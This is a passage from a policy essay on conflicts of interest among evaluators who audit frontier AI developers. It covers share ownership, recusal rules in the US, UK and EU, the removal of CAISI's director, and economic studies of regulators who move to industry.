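Britain leaves more to the department's judgement. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare any shares or business interests, their own or their immediate family's, that they could further through their official position. The department can then tell them what to do about a holding, including to sell it. The code has no fixed one-year restriction on matters involving a former employer. This lets AISI use a new recruit's knowledge while it is fresh, but outsiders have to trust that somebody has looked carefully at the recruit's ties.

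AISI doesn't seem to have published its own policy on evaluators' shareholdings. The best-known precedent concerns its chair, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies. When the government appointed him in 2023 to run the taskforce that became AISI, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. It isn't clear whether AISI asks the same of a researcher who joins from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A published rule would help candidates as well as the public, since someone with most of their savings in one company needs to know before resigning whether they would have to sell their shares.

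The EU's Staff Regulations require the Commission to check for conflicts of interest before it recruits an official. Candidates must declare any actual or potential conflict on a form. Officials may not deal with a matter in which they have a personal interest, including a family or financial interest, that could impair their independence. They must report such an interest, and the Commission can take them off the matter.

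The regulations also bar EU officials from keeping or acquiring an interest in a company that is under their institution's authority or has dealings with it, if the interest is large enough to impair their independence. Every developer the EU AI Office supervises is such a company. The regulations don't set a threshold, so a recruit with $20,000 in Google shares would need an individual decision. Officials must also report a spouse's job, and the Commission can move them to another post if the two jobs are incompatible. Similar duties apply to temporary and contract staff, who include many of the Office's technical recruits.

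### Shares that are hard to sell

Shares in Google or Meta are fairly easy to divest because they trade on a stock exchange. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company can restrict who buys them. Anthropic (2026) warned in February that any sale its board had not approved was void, so the buyer would not become a shareholder. It also barred special purpose vehicles, which investors set up to hold an asset, from acquiring its stock. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported in May that the warning named eight trading platforms.

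A company could influence who audits it if former employees must sell their shares before joining the audit team and the company's board must approve the sale. The company could then keep a knowledgeable critic off the team by not approving the sale.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price was $83, and the first trade was at $111.50. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* gives a closing price 17.1% above the offer, or about $97. Lock-up agreements still prevent most existing holders from selling freely. These last up to 180 days for most of them, until about mid-May 2027, and up to 365 days for the founders and the largest holders. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a long series of partial releases that let some holders, including former employees, sell some shares early.

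Current Anthropic employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results early next year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. A former employee with $2 million in vested shares would have $1.8 million left after the first sale and $1.1 million after the second, if the same rules apply to former employees and the share price doesn't change. An institute that hired them this winter would have to keep them off any Anthropic audit for months, even if they sold at every opportunity.

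After those two windows, Anthropic's employees have to sell through trading plans, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many then have to wait 60 days before the first sale. Similar plans would suit evaluators, who could break insider trading law if they sold a listed company's shares after reading unpublished audit evidence about it. An evaluator should therefore complete the sale, or at least commit to it, before seeing any records.

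Once a company is listed, its shares can also qualify for the American exemption for small holdings. The $15,000 limit would cover about 180 Anthropic shares at the offer price. Shares in a private company don't qualify, however little they are worth.

OpenAI is still private. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported the delay in September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*. If the listing comes with a lock-up like Anthropic's, a former OpenAI researcher who joins a government institute now might not be able to sell all their shares until 2028, unless OpenAI arranges or approves an earlier sale.

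American officials can get tax relief when ethics rules force them to sell investments. They apply to the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before the sale, then put the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. They can then defer tax on the gain until they sell the new investments. On a $2 million gain, an official paying the top federal rate of 23.8% would otherwise owe $476,000 at once. The relief also covers shares belonging to a spouse or dependent child, but not the income tax due when shares vest. It isn't available to special government employees, a category that includes many part-time advisers. It also doesn't compensate evaluators for gains they miss if the share price rises after they sell.

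### Six specialists and three developers

A small team can quickly run out of eligible people. Suppose an institute has six machine learning specialists, five of whom left AI developers within the past year. Two left developer A and still own A shares. Two left developer B, and one of them owns B shares while the other has sold all their shares. One left developer C and owns A shares from a job at A that ended more than a year ago. The sixth came from a university and owns no shares, but is married to someone who owns B shares.

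| Who has to stand aside | Left to judge A | Left to judge B | Left to judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who left the company within the past year | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Also people who own its shares | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Also people who own a rival's shares | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Also people whose spouses own shares in it or a rival | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An audit needs at least two machine learning researchers, one of them with recent frontier experience. The institute can staff all three audits under the first two rules. The rule on rivals' shares prevents it from staffing the audit of B, and one evaluator's marriage then prevents it from staffing the other two.

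The first two rows follow American law and ethics rules fairly closely. The third row depends on how an ethics official reads "direct and predictable". A strict reading is defensible, but the institute should know how serious the drawbacks would be.

Selling the shares would help more than hiring. A seventh specialist with no ties would add one person to each column, so under the rule on rivals' shares the institute would have three people for A, two for B and three for C. If the existing six and their spouses sold all their shares instead, it would have four for A, four for B and five for C.

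AISI has around 90 technical staff, so it can probably replace evaluators who have conflicts of interest with others on staff. CAISI and the EU AI Office have fewer people, and the problem gets worse if an institute recruits most of its researchers from one company. For example, a team of five researchers who had all recently left Google couldn't audit Google.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts differ on whether Burns had already started the job and on why he lost it.

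Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department selected Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. An earlier version of the story had said that Burns would leave CAISI, which would imply that he had joined it. The Daily Signal, which published the story, repeated the onboarding account in July in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

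The Washington Post gave a different account, summarised by MeriTalk, in which Burns was asked to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. NDTV reports that he left less than a week after taking office, and SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* says the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

The accounts may not differ much on timing, since a new official can start work before the paperwork is finished. They mainly disagree about the reason for the change. The department praised Fall's scientific leadership but didn't explain what had changed since it chose Burns. The Post's explanation fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Mitchell cites an Axios report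 that the National Security Agency was nevertheless using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. If the Post is right, the government treated having worked at Anthropic as disqualifying while one of its own agencies relied on the company's model.

Burns also had an ordinary conflict of interest, because he had recently left a company that CAISI tests. He would probably have needed to recuse himself from matters involving the company for up to a year or get permission to take part. That is awkward for a director and could have been a legitimate reason to choose somebody else. But neither the department's statement nor MeriTalk's summary of the Post's reporting mentions recusal or shares.

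When Burns gave up his job at Anthropic, he would normally have forfeited any unvested shares. Seven months later, Anthropic's IPO price valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, including staff options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, so even a small forfeited grant might have become very valuable. A certificate of divestiture wouldn't have helped him with forfeited shares, because it covers only shares a person already owns.

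Other candidates could reasonably conclude that following the ethics rules won't protect them. A researcher can sell every share and recuse themselves from every decision about a former employer, but they can't change where they worked. They also can't easily predict which companies will be out of favour with the administration. NDTV reported that the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds in June, then lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later. If the administration avoids people from companies it is quarrelling with, the centre will recruit mainly from companies on good terms with the White House, and its judgements will be less credible.

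A government could easily reduce the risk to candidates by finishing the political vetting before asking them to resign from their jobs, and by confirming in writing that it knows where they used to work. If the White House really did learn about Burns's Anthropic job only after his appointment, written confirmation would have prevented the embarrassment.

### Donors who also own shares

Evaluators can also have indirect ties to companies through their employers' funders. The best-documented American example comes from AI policy and predates speedup claims. Jason Matheny, a senior official in the Biden White House, used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to borrow Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington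 Examiner, 2026) reports that CSET received $97 million, almost all of its funding, from the foundation Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The foundation got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained in 2024 that such arrangements let AI companies influence policy from inside the government. His evidence was mostly connections between people and companies. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. But someone worried about Chinese military power could support the same limits without owning any shares. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying his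 salary, but the government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers paid for his time in the White House. The Washington Examiner also points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

An evaluator on loan from a donor-funded nonprofit could have a similar problem, even if nobody gave them instructions, because they would know what the main donor believes and that the nonprofit has to raise money again next year. A donor who worries about runaway AI progress may find a high speedup estimate more persuasive, and one who owns AI shares has the same mixed incentives as any other shareholder. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away when Anthropic's shares rise, unless it has sold them.

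Section 208 covers these ties only partly. If the evaluator is still an employee of the lending organisation, that organisation's financial interests count as the evaluator's own, but its donors' interests don't. An institute that borrows staff should ask who the lender's largest donors are and whether those donors own shares in frontier developers, and publish the answers with the audit. It should also refund the salary, as the White House did with Buchanan's. The evaluator would still have reason to worry about the next grant, but the donor wouldn't be paying for the audit.

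### Whether to exclude former developer staff

A government might prefer to exclude anyone who has worked for a frontier developer, because some ties are very hard to manage. Recusal deals with one company at a time, and ethics forms can't record habits of thought. Someone who learned to measure progress at one company may see its method as natural and every other company's as odd. A ban would also be easy for the public to understand. When an audit finds that a company has crossed a safety threshold, people who dislike the result will look up where the evaluators used to work.

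A ban on evaluators with ties to the company would exclude the team's recent frontier researcher, the hardest member to replace. A team of outsiders would have to rely on the company's current staff to explain how they work, and those staff have much stronger ties to the company than a former employee who has sold their shares.

People who have never worked for a developer aren't neutral either. The team that had agents write research papers included known sceptics of imminent AI self-improvement, and METR's past findings may have influenced its staff's survey answers. A ban on former developer staff would not address either leaning.

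Supporters of a ban could answer that former staff can still explain records while outsiders reach the conclusions. This would work for many questions, but a former employee who supplied the estimate of how much research time goes to coding could determine the result without having a vote, as could a person explaining the records on the company's behalf.

Barring evaluators from owning shares in the companies they judge makes more sense than excluding everyone with ties to those companies. Financial ties are the easiest to remove once there is a market for the shares, and in the example of six specialists, removing them left enough people for every audit. An institute could keep recent hires off audits of their former employer for a year, except to answer factual questions, and assign them to audits of that company's competitors in the meantime. It would have to watch for hostility toward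 those competitors, which is more likely to matter under this arrangement.

Independent estimates would help with that. In an audit of C, the institute could ask a former employee of A and a former employee of B to write down their figures and reasons before talking to each other. If one arrives at 1.4 and the other at 1.9, the team can find the choice that explains the difference and test it. If they agree, C can't easily blame the result on either evaluator's former employer, though both could still be wrong in the same way because they learned the job in the same industry.

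## Evaluators who leave for the companies they judged

An evaluator who has sold every share in a developer may still hope to work there. The hope is reasonable, since a senior researcher can earn about five times as much at an AI company as at a government institute. American law requires officials to stand aside from matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job, but it can't cover an ambition they have never mentioned to anyone. Economists have studied this problem in other fields as the "revolving door", the movement of staff between a regulator and the companies it examines.

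### Going easy or showing off

The hope of a company job could change an evaluator's work in two opposite ways. Evaluators might go easy on a company so that it will hire them (capture), or they might be strict and thorough because companies want to hire capable people (signalling). deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, trace the signalling idea to two economists writing in 1995. Yeon-Koo Che argued that officials invest in expertise if companies will later pay for it, and David Salant argued that they enforce rules aggressively to show their competence. The effect depends on what the company wants from the officials it hires. If it wants technical knowledge, officials have a reason to acquire some, but if it wants influence over their old colleagues, they have a reason to befriend those colleagues while they still work together.

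A company may want either a high or a low speedup estimate, so an evaluator who goes easy on it would mostly do so by accepting its own figure. An evaluator hoping for a job might take the company's word that coding used to fill 60% of research time. One who wanted to look clever would interview staff, find that the share was 70%, and explain why the difference matters. The same person could easily do both, carefully checking every denominator but giving way on the one judgement the company cares about.

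### Who becomes a regulator and who leaves

A company can weaken an institute by hiring its best people, even if it corrupts no one. Bond and Glode (2014) modeled this in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, where skilled and less skilled workers choose between banking and regulating banks. Skilled workers succeed more often in either job. Regulators also get a benefit that bankers don't, such as the satisfaction of public service.

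In an invented example of the model, skilled workers succeed at 80% of their tasks and less skilled workers at 40%. A bank pays $500,000 per success and a regulator pays $300,000. Skilled workers therefore expect to earn $400,000 at the bank and $240,000 at the regulator, a difference of $160,000. Less skilled workers expect $200,000 and $120,000, a difference of only $80,000. If everyone values public service at $100,000, the less skilled become regulators and the skilled become bankers. Bond and Glode write that "the job that people intrinsically enjoy more ends up with worse workers".

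(The full model also lets bankers gain from misconduct, with some chance that a regulator catches them. The result holds as long as the appeal of regulating exceeds the expected gain from misconduct.)

In a second version of the model, people go into regulation for the training. Young regulators are more likely than young bankers to become skilled, and they can change jobs later at a cost, which is $120,000 in the example. Regulators who have become skilled leave because they would gain $160,000 before that cost, while the others would gain only $80,000 and stay. The regulatory agency therefore loses the people who learned the most, and it loses more of them during a boom, when banks can pay more.

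The model doesn't address whether the people who leave were lenient beforehand. But it implies that closing the revolving door could backfire, because the prospect of a better-paid job later helps attract young recruits. Bond and Glode also suggest a reason for people to move from companies into government. Another $100,000 matters less to someone who is already rich, so public service becomes relatively more attractive. That could help explain how AISI recruited senior people from companies.

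Their model fits an AI institute imperfectly because it assumes that several less skilled workers can replace a skilled one. Three evaluators who have never trained a large AI model can't replace one who has.

### Bank regulators and SEC lawyers

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, studied the careers of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators, using CVs from a professional networking site. They compared movements between jobs with economic conditions and with how often regulators in each state took action against banks. More people entered and left regulation when enforcement was intense, though departures rose much less.

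Lucca and colleagues think their results fit "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge, better than the idea that banks mainly reward leniency. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, you would expect them to hire more regulators when enforcement was lax. Regulatory schooling could cause a different problem, because officials might favour rules complicated enough to make their knowledge valuable. An evaluator with similar motives might design an audit that no one else can explain.

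About 10% of the people in the sample switched between regulation and industry in a year, according to Cochrane (2014), and the flow had doubled since the financial crisis. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) reports that 88% of the regulators who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, but only 64% of those who started in 2008. Career data can't show how a particular examiner treated a particular bank, so it is fairly weak evidence against capture.

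deHaan and colleagues got closer to individual decisions. They followed 336 trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

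SEC lawyers who left for firms specialising in defence against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm of middling specialisation, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. The data didn't show the same toughness among lawyers who joined other kinds of firm, as would be expected if the most able lawyers were just both tougher and more employable.

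The study also found some signs of favours. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker when the SEC lawyers who later joined the specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to the SEC's leadership, or went to firms with many former SEC staff. More seriously, the study couldn't cover investigations that ended without charges, because the SEC doesn't release data on them. A lawyer could have dropped a case to please a future employer, and the study would have missed it. An evaluator could similarly favour a future employer by not asking for a record.

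They also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms and found no systematic difference in how tough these lawyers were. That is mildly encouraging for an institute that wants to hire from AI companies, though the sample was smaller and the lawyers hadn't come from the companies they were suing.

### Executives, patents and credit ratings

In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied American financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, measures of the firm's risk fell and it did more to manage risk, which suggests that firms hired former regulators for their expertise. Share prices rose by 0.6% relative to the industry on the day a firm announced a hire, and by 0.8% when the hire was for the board or one of the three most senior executive posts. Investors might have expected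 better management or better connections, and the price rise doesn't show which. Neither result shows what the new executives did while they were still regulators.

The strongest evidence of capture comes from the US patent office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners leave to join such firms. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each specialised unit, so examiners can't pick out easy applications from firms they favour.

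Examiners who later moved to a law firm granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firm that hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The gap remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions made by the same examiner. These examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might well have hoped to work. The effect was stronger in years when firms were hiring a lot. The patents granted to future employers also seem to have been worse, since they received 21% to 27% fewer citations.

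Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern even if no one made a corrupt deal. Junior examiners also had a lot of freedom, because supervisors were too busy to check most of their decisions properly.

Two studies of credit ratings help reconcile these results. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and their analysts often move to the companies they grade. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but not those of other firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation in ratings.

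In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. She measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected each rating. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious investment bank. The prospect of such a job also seemed to make analysts work harder, since their accuracy improved by 38% to 44% when that prospect rose by one standard deviation.

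Kempf also found favouritism. Optimism about a particular bank's deals raised an analyst's chance of getting a job at that bank, though general optimism didn't help. According to ProMarket's account of her work, analysts became less accurate about a future employer's securities in their last year at Moody's.

| Study | People studied | Main finding | Prediction it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucca and colleagues | Over 35,000 bank regulators | More arrivals and departures when enforcement is intense | Signalling, weakly |
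| deHaan and colleagues | 336 SEC lawyers | Tougher cases by lawyers who joined specialist defence firms | Signalling, with exceptions |
| Shive and Forster | Regulators hired as executives | Lower risk at the firm after the hire | Neither directly, though it fits hiring for expertise |
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | 12.6–17.6% more patents for the future employer | Capture |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Credit rating analysts | Inflated ratings for the future employer | Capture |
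| Kempf | 245 Moody's analysts | More accuracy overall, but a reward for favouring one bank | Both |

The studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Those that support signalling mostly measure how good or tough people are in general, while those that support capture measure how people treat a particular future employer. The same person can evaluate four developers very well and be too lenient with a fifth that later hires them.

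### Which of these jobs resembles a speedup audit

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reasonably argues that how desirable the revolving door is varies from agency to agency. Kempf's analysts probably most resemble a small team that audits a handful of developers. They used uncertain models to produce a number, small differences in that number mattered because of thresholds, and their most attractive future employers were a few large banks whose deals they had rated. The main difference is that the analysts worked for Moody's, a private company paid by the issuers of the securities it rated.

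SEC lawyers are a less reassuring comparison than they first appear. They left for law firms, not the companies accused of misconduct, and a tough case could bring such firms more business. They also worked partly in public, so any firm could look up what a lawyer had achieved in court. But much of a speedup audit is confidential. The company under audit can see how good the evaluator is, while its rivals see only the published summary. An evaluator can therefore best demonstrate their skill to the company they are judging, which is also the one they might be tempted to please.

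A bias of 2% in either direction, trivial in most research, could decide which side of a warning threshold a company falls on. One of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, just below the company's threshold of two.

Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect favouritism statistically because patent examiners made so many decisions. An institute that does ten audits a year and loses two evaluators to industry will never have enough data to do that. It will have to design its audits to prevent favouritism, because it probably won't be able to tell afterwards whether any occurred.

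### What KPMG's new recruits brought with them

An evaluator can also do damage after leaving. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had performed badly in inspections by the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. A second PCAOB employee joined the firm a few months later.

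According to the SEC, the recruits then obtained more lists from a PCAOB employee who was looking for a job at KPMG. The firm's staff reviewed the audits on the lists and revised the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017, after someone inside KPMG reported it. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams.

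Developers could use the same kind of information. If a company knew which teams an institute would interview, or which weeks of job logs it would sample, it could prepare those teams and tidy those logs. Without falsifying anything, it could ask staff to write up failed experiments only during a sampled period.

An evaluator who has seen a company's research data could also take its secrets to a rival. Suppose someone audits developer A and then joins developer B. They may know how A divides its computing power, how efficiently it turns that power into better models, and which research directions it has abandoned. The abandoned directions may be especially valuable. Knowing that A worked on an idea for three months and gave up could save B three months, and the leak would leave no suspicious file on B's computers because B would never run the experiment.

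Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements cover much of what evaluators learn, but they are easier to enforce when someone copies a document than when someone remembers a conversation. Limiting access works better. For example, Anthropic's embedded evaluators from METR can't see model architecture, so they have less to carry to another company.

An institute has cheaper ways to protect its own plans. It could randomly choose which records to sample just before requesting them, so that for most of the year there is no list to steal. It should also remove people from audits as soon as they start talking to a developer about a job. A waiting period for departing staff would have done little to stop the KPMG informant who was still at the PCAOB.

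### Who has left so far

The clearest case in AI is Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute that became CAISI. She held the post for a year and left in February 2025. As director, she oversaw the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*).

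Kelly's move shows that the head of an institute can join a company the institute tests, but it isn't evidence that she favoured Anthropic. OpenAI signed an agreement at the same time, the change of administration gave her an ordinary reason to leave, and her new job isn't about testing models. A technical evaluator who joined Anthropic after spending three months with its internal data would be a harder case.

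There don't seem to be well-documented cases of evaluators moving from AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office to an AI developer. Some probably have, given how many technical people AISI employs and how many developers are hiring in London. But these organizations don't appear to publish where their staff go, so the lack of documented cases isn't good evidence that few have left.

Most of the publicised moves involve politicians and policy advisers. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on emerging technology in 2025, announced in June 2026 that he would lead OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team, as Page reported in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026). Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, has joined Anthropic's board.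 CNBC's October 2026 report on White House officials hired by OpenAI and Anthropic was also about policy staff.

These people may well know how government officials think about AI companies, and whom to call, which fits the version of the theory in which companies hire for connections. We can infer little from them about evaluators, whose main value to a developer would be technical. A former White House adviser helps a company better understand the next regulation, but the company might learn how a competitor trains its models by hiring a former evaluator.

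### The rules on leaving

American law mostly restricts whom former officials may contact, not where they may work. Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars them from representing another party before the government on a specific matter in which they took part personally and substantially. An audit of one company would almost certainly count. The ban lasts two years for matters that were merely under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials also face a one-year cooling-off period, during which they may not try to influence their old department on anyone else's behalf.

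A former evaluator could obey all of these rules while working for the company they had just audited. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* describes how Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former head of enforcement, couldn't appear before the SEC for his new firm's clients for a year but could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A former evaluator could likewise stay out of meetings with the institute but give a developer valuable advice on how to answer the institute's questions.

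The one-year rule may not apply to most of the American centre's technical staff. Outside certain senior posts, it covers only people whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of the second level of the Executive Schedule. In 2025 that threshold was about $195,230, roughly $30 above the ordinary federal maximum of $195,200, so an evaluator at the top of the ordinary scale was not covered. The House bill that would raise the pay of up to 15 experts would bring the best-paid among them under the rule, which may be a useful side effect.

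Under Britain's Business Appointment Rules, civil servants may need permission before they take an outside post within two years of leaving. For those below the senior grades, the period is usually one year, and they need to apply only in certain circumstances, for instance if they dealt officially with the new employer or saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Either condition would probably apply to someone who had audited a developer. The department can impose a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby the government. However, the rules are not statutory, so a department would have to rely on the employment contract to stop a determined researcher from joining a company.

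The EU has the strongest rule on paper. Former officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can attach conditions or forbid it. For a year after leaving, senior officials may not lobby their former colleagues on matters they used to handle. But the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission in 2022 for its reluctance to forbid moves even when they posed a serious risk.

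None of the three sets of rules covers the people who know most about a developer's research speed, because those people work at METR, a nonprofit. Only METR's contracts with staff and developers limit where its evaluators can go next, and most noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, where METR is based. A METR researcher could therefore spend 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and join OpenAI the following month, as long as they kept Anthropic's secrets. No government requires a tighter arrangement, though METR and Anthropic both have good reasons to want one.

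### What a longer wait would cost

PBS reports that Sheila Bair, who used to run the American agency that insures bank deposits, has proposed a lifetime ban for bank regulators. A similar ban at AI institutes would remove much of the temptation, but it would also rule out most candidates, because a 30-year-old machine learning researcher is unlikely to give up the main employers in their field for good.

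Even a one-year ban would be expensive for recent frontier researchers, whom an audit team needs most. They could easily lose several hundred thousand dollars in pay while waiting, on top of what they lost by joining the government, and their knowledge of daily practice would be out of date by then. Tabakovic and Wollmann found the strongest evidence of capture, but they warn that cooling-off periods can deter talented people from joining, and that the prospect of a later job may make them work harder.

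Kempf suggests a narrower ban that would apply only to companies an analyst had recently rated. This is a sensible compromise for most regulators. But a team of four that audits five developers twice a year will soon have judged every major employer in the industry, so the narrow ban will become a general one.

An institute could avoid this by limiting each evaluator to two developers. Someone who had audited A and B could still join C, D or E straight away. The institute would need more people, and the restrictions on recruits from A or B would make the schedule harder to fill. AISI could probably manage it with 90 technical staff. The EU AI Office and the American centre might have to share evaluators or borrow some from universities. The limit would not stop an evaluator from taking A's secrets to C, so the institute would still need to strictly limit what each person can see.

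Paid leave would make a short ban much easier to accept. AI companies already use it. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing researchers in Britain on full pay for up to a year so that they couldn't start work at a rival. Six months' pay for an evaluator at the top of AISI's scale would cost £72,500 (about $98,000), or about 0.1% of the institute's annual budget. The evaluator would still lose out, since a senior company package is worth about $488,000 over six months, but they could cover their rent.

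Six months would also be long enough for much of what departing evaluators knew about another company's current experiments to lose its value. That would make them less useful to their next employer, but also less of a risk to the last company they audited. This is the only way the short life of frontier knowledge helps an institute.

Longer terms would reduce the number of departures. An economist or data engineer could reasonably serve five years, because their skills last. After five years, a frontier researcher would no longer have recent frontier experience, so the institute has to accept some turnover in that post. The institute could take the evaluator off audits of likely employers in the final months of a fixed term, since Kempf found that analysts' ratings of future employers became less accurate in their last year. The evaluator could spend those months training a successor or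 building tests.

Institutes should also check the work of evaluators who have left. Since the financial crisis, American law has required rating agencies to review an analyst's recent ratings of a company if the analyst goes to work there. An AI institute could ask two other evaluators to repeat the main judgements in any audit of the new employer in the previous year. They would look especially closely at choices such as the coding share or the baseline period, where a different reasonable answer would have changed the result. This might take a week or two, since the institute would already have the data.

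Publishing which evaluators joined which companies would cost almost nothing. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, already does some of this for political staff in its public list, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). An institute could do it more reliably for its own evaluators by listing each person's new employer and the developers they had audited. Some staff, particularly junior ones, might object on privacy grounds, but the institute could tell candidates about the policy before they accept the job. Publication would let outsiders ask about specific audits instead of suspecting everyone who had left, though it wouldn't prove that anyone had been fair.

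The best trade-off among these measures is probably to require evaluators to take six months of paid leave before joining a company they have audited, and to review their recent work on that company. A two-year or permanent ban, though it might look tougher, would mostly deter people from joining the institute rather than keep evaluators from leaving for industry.
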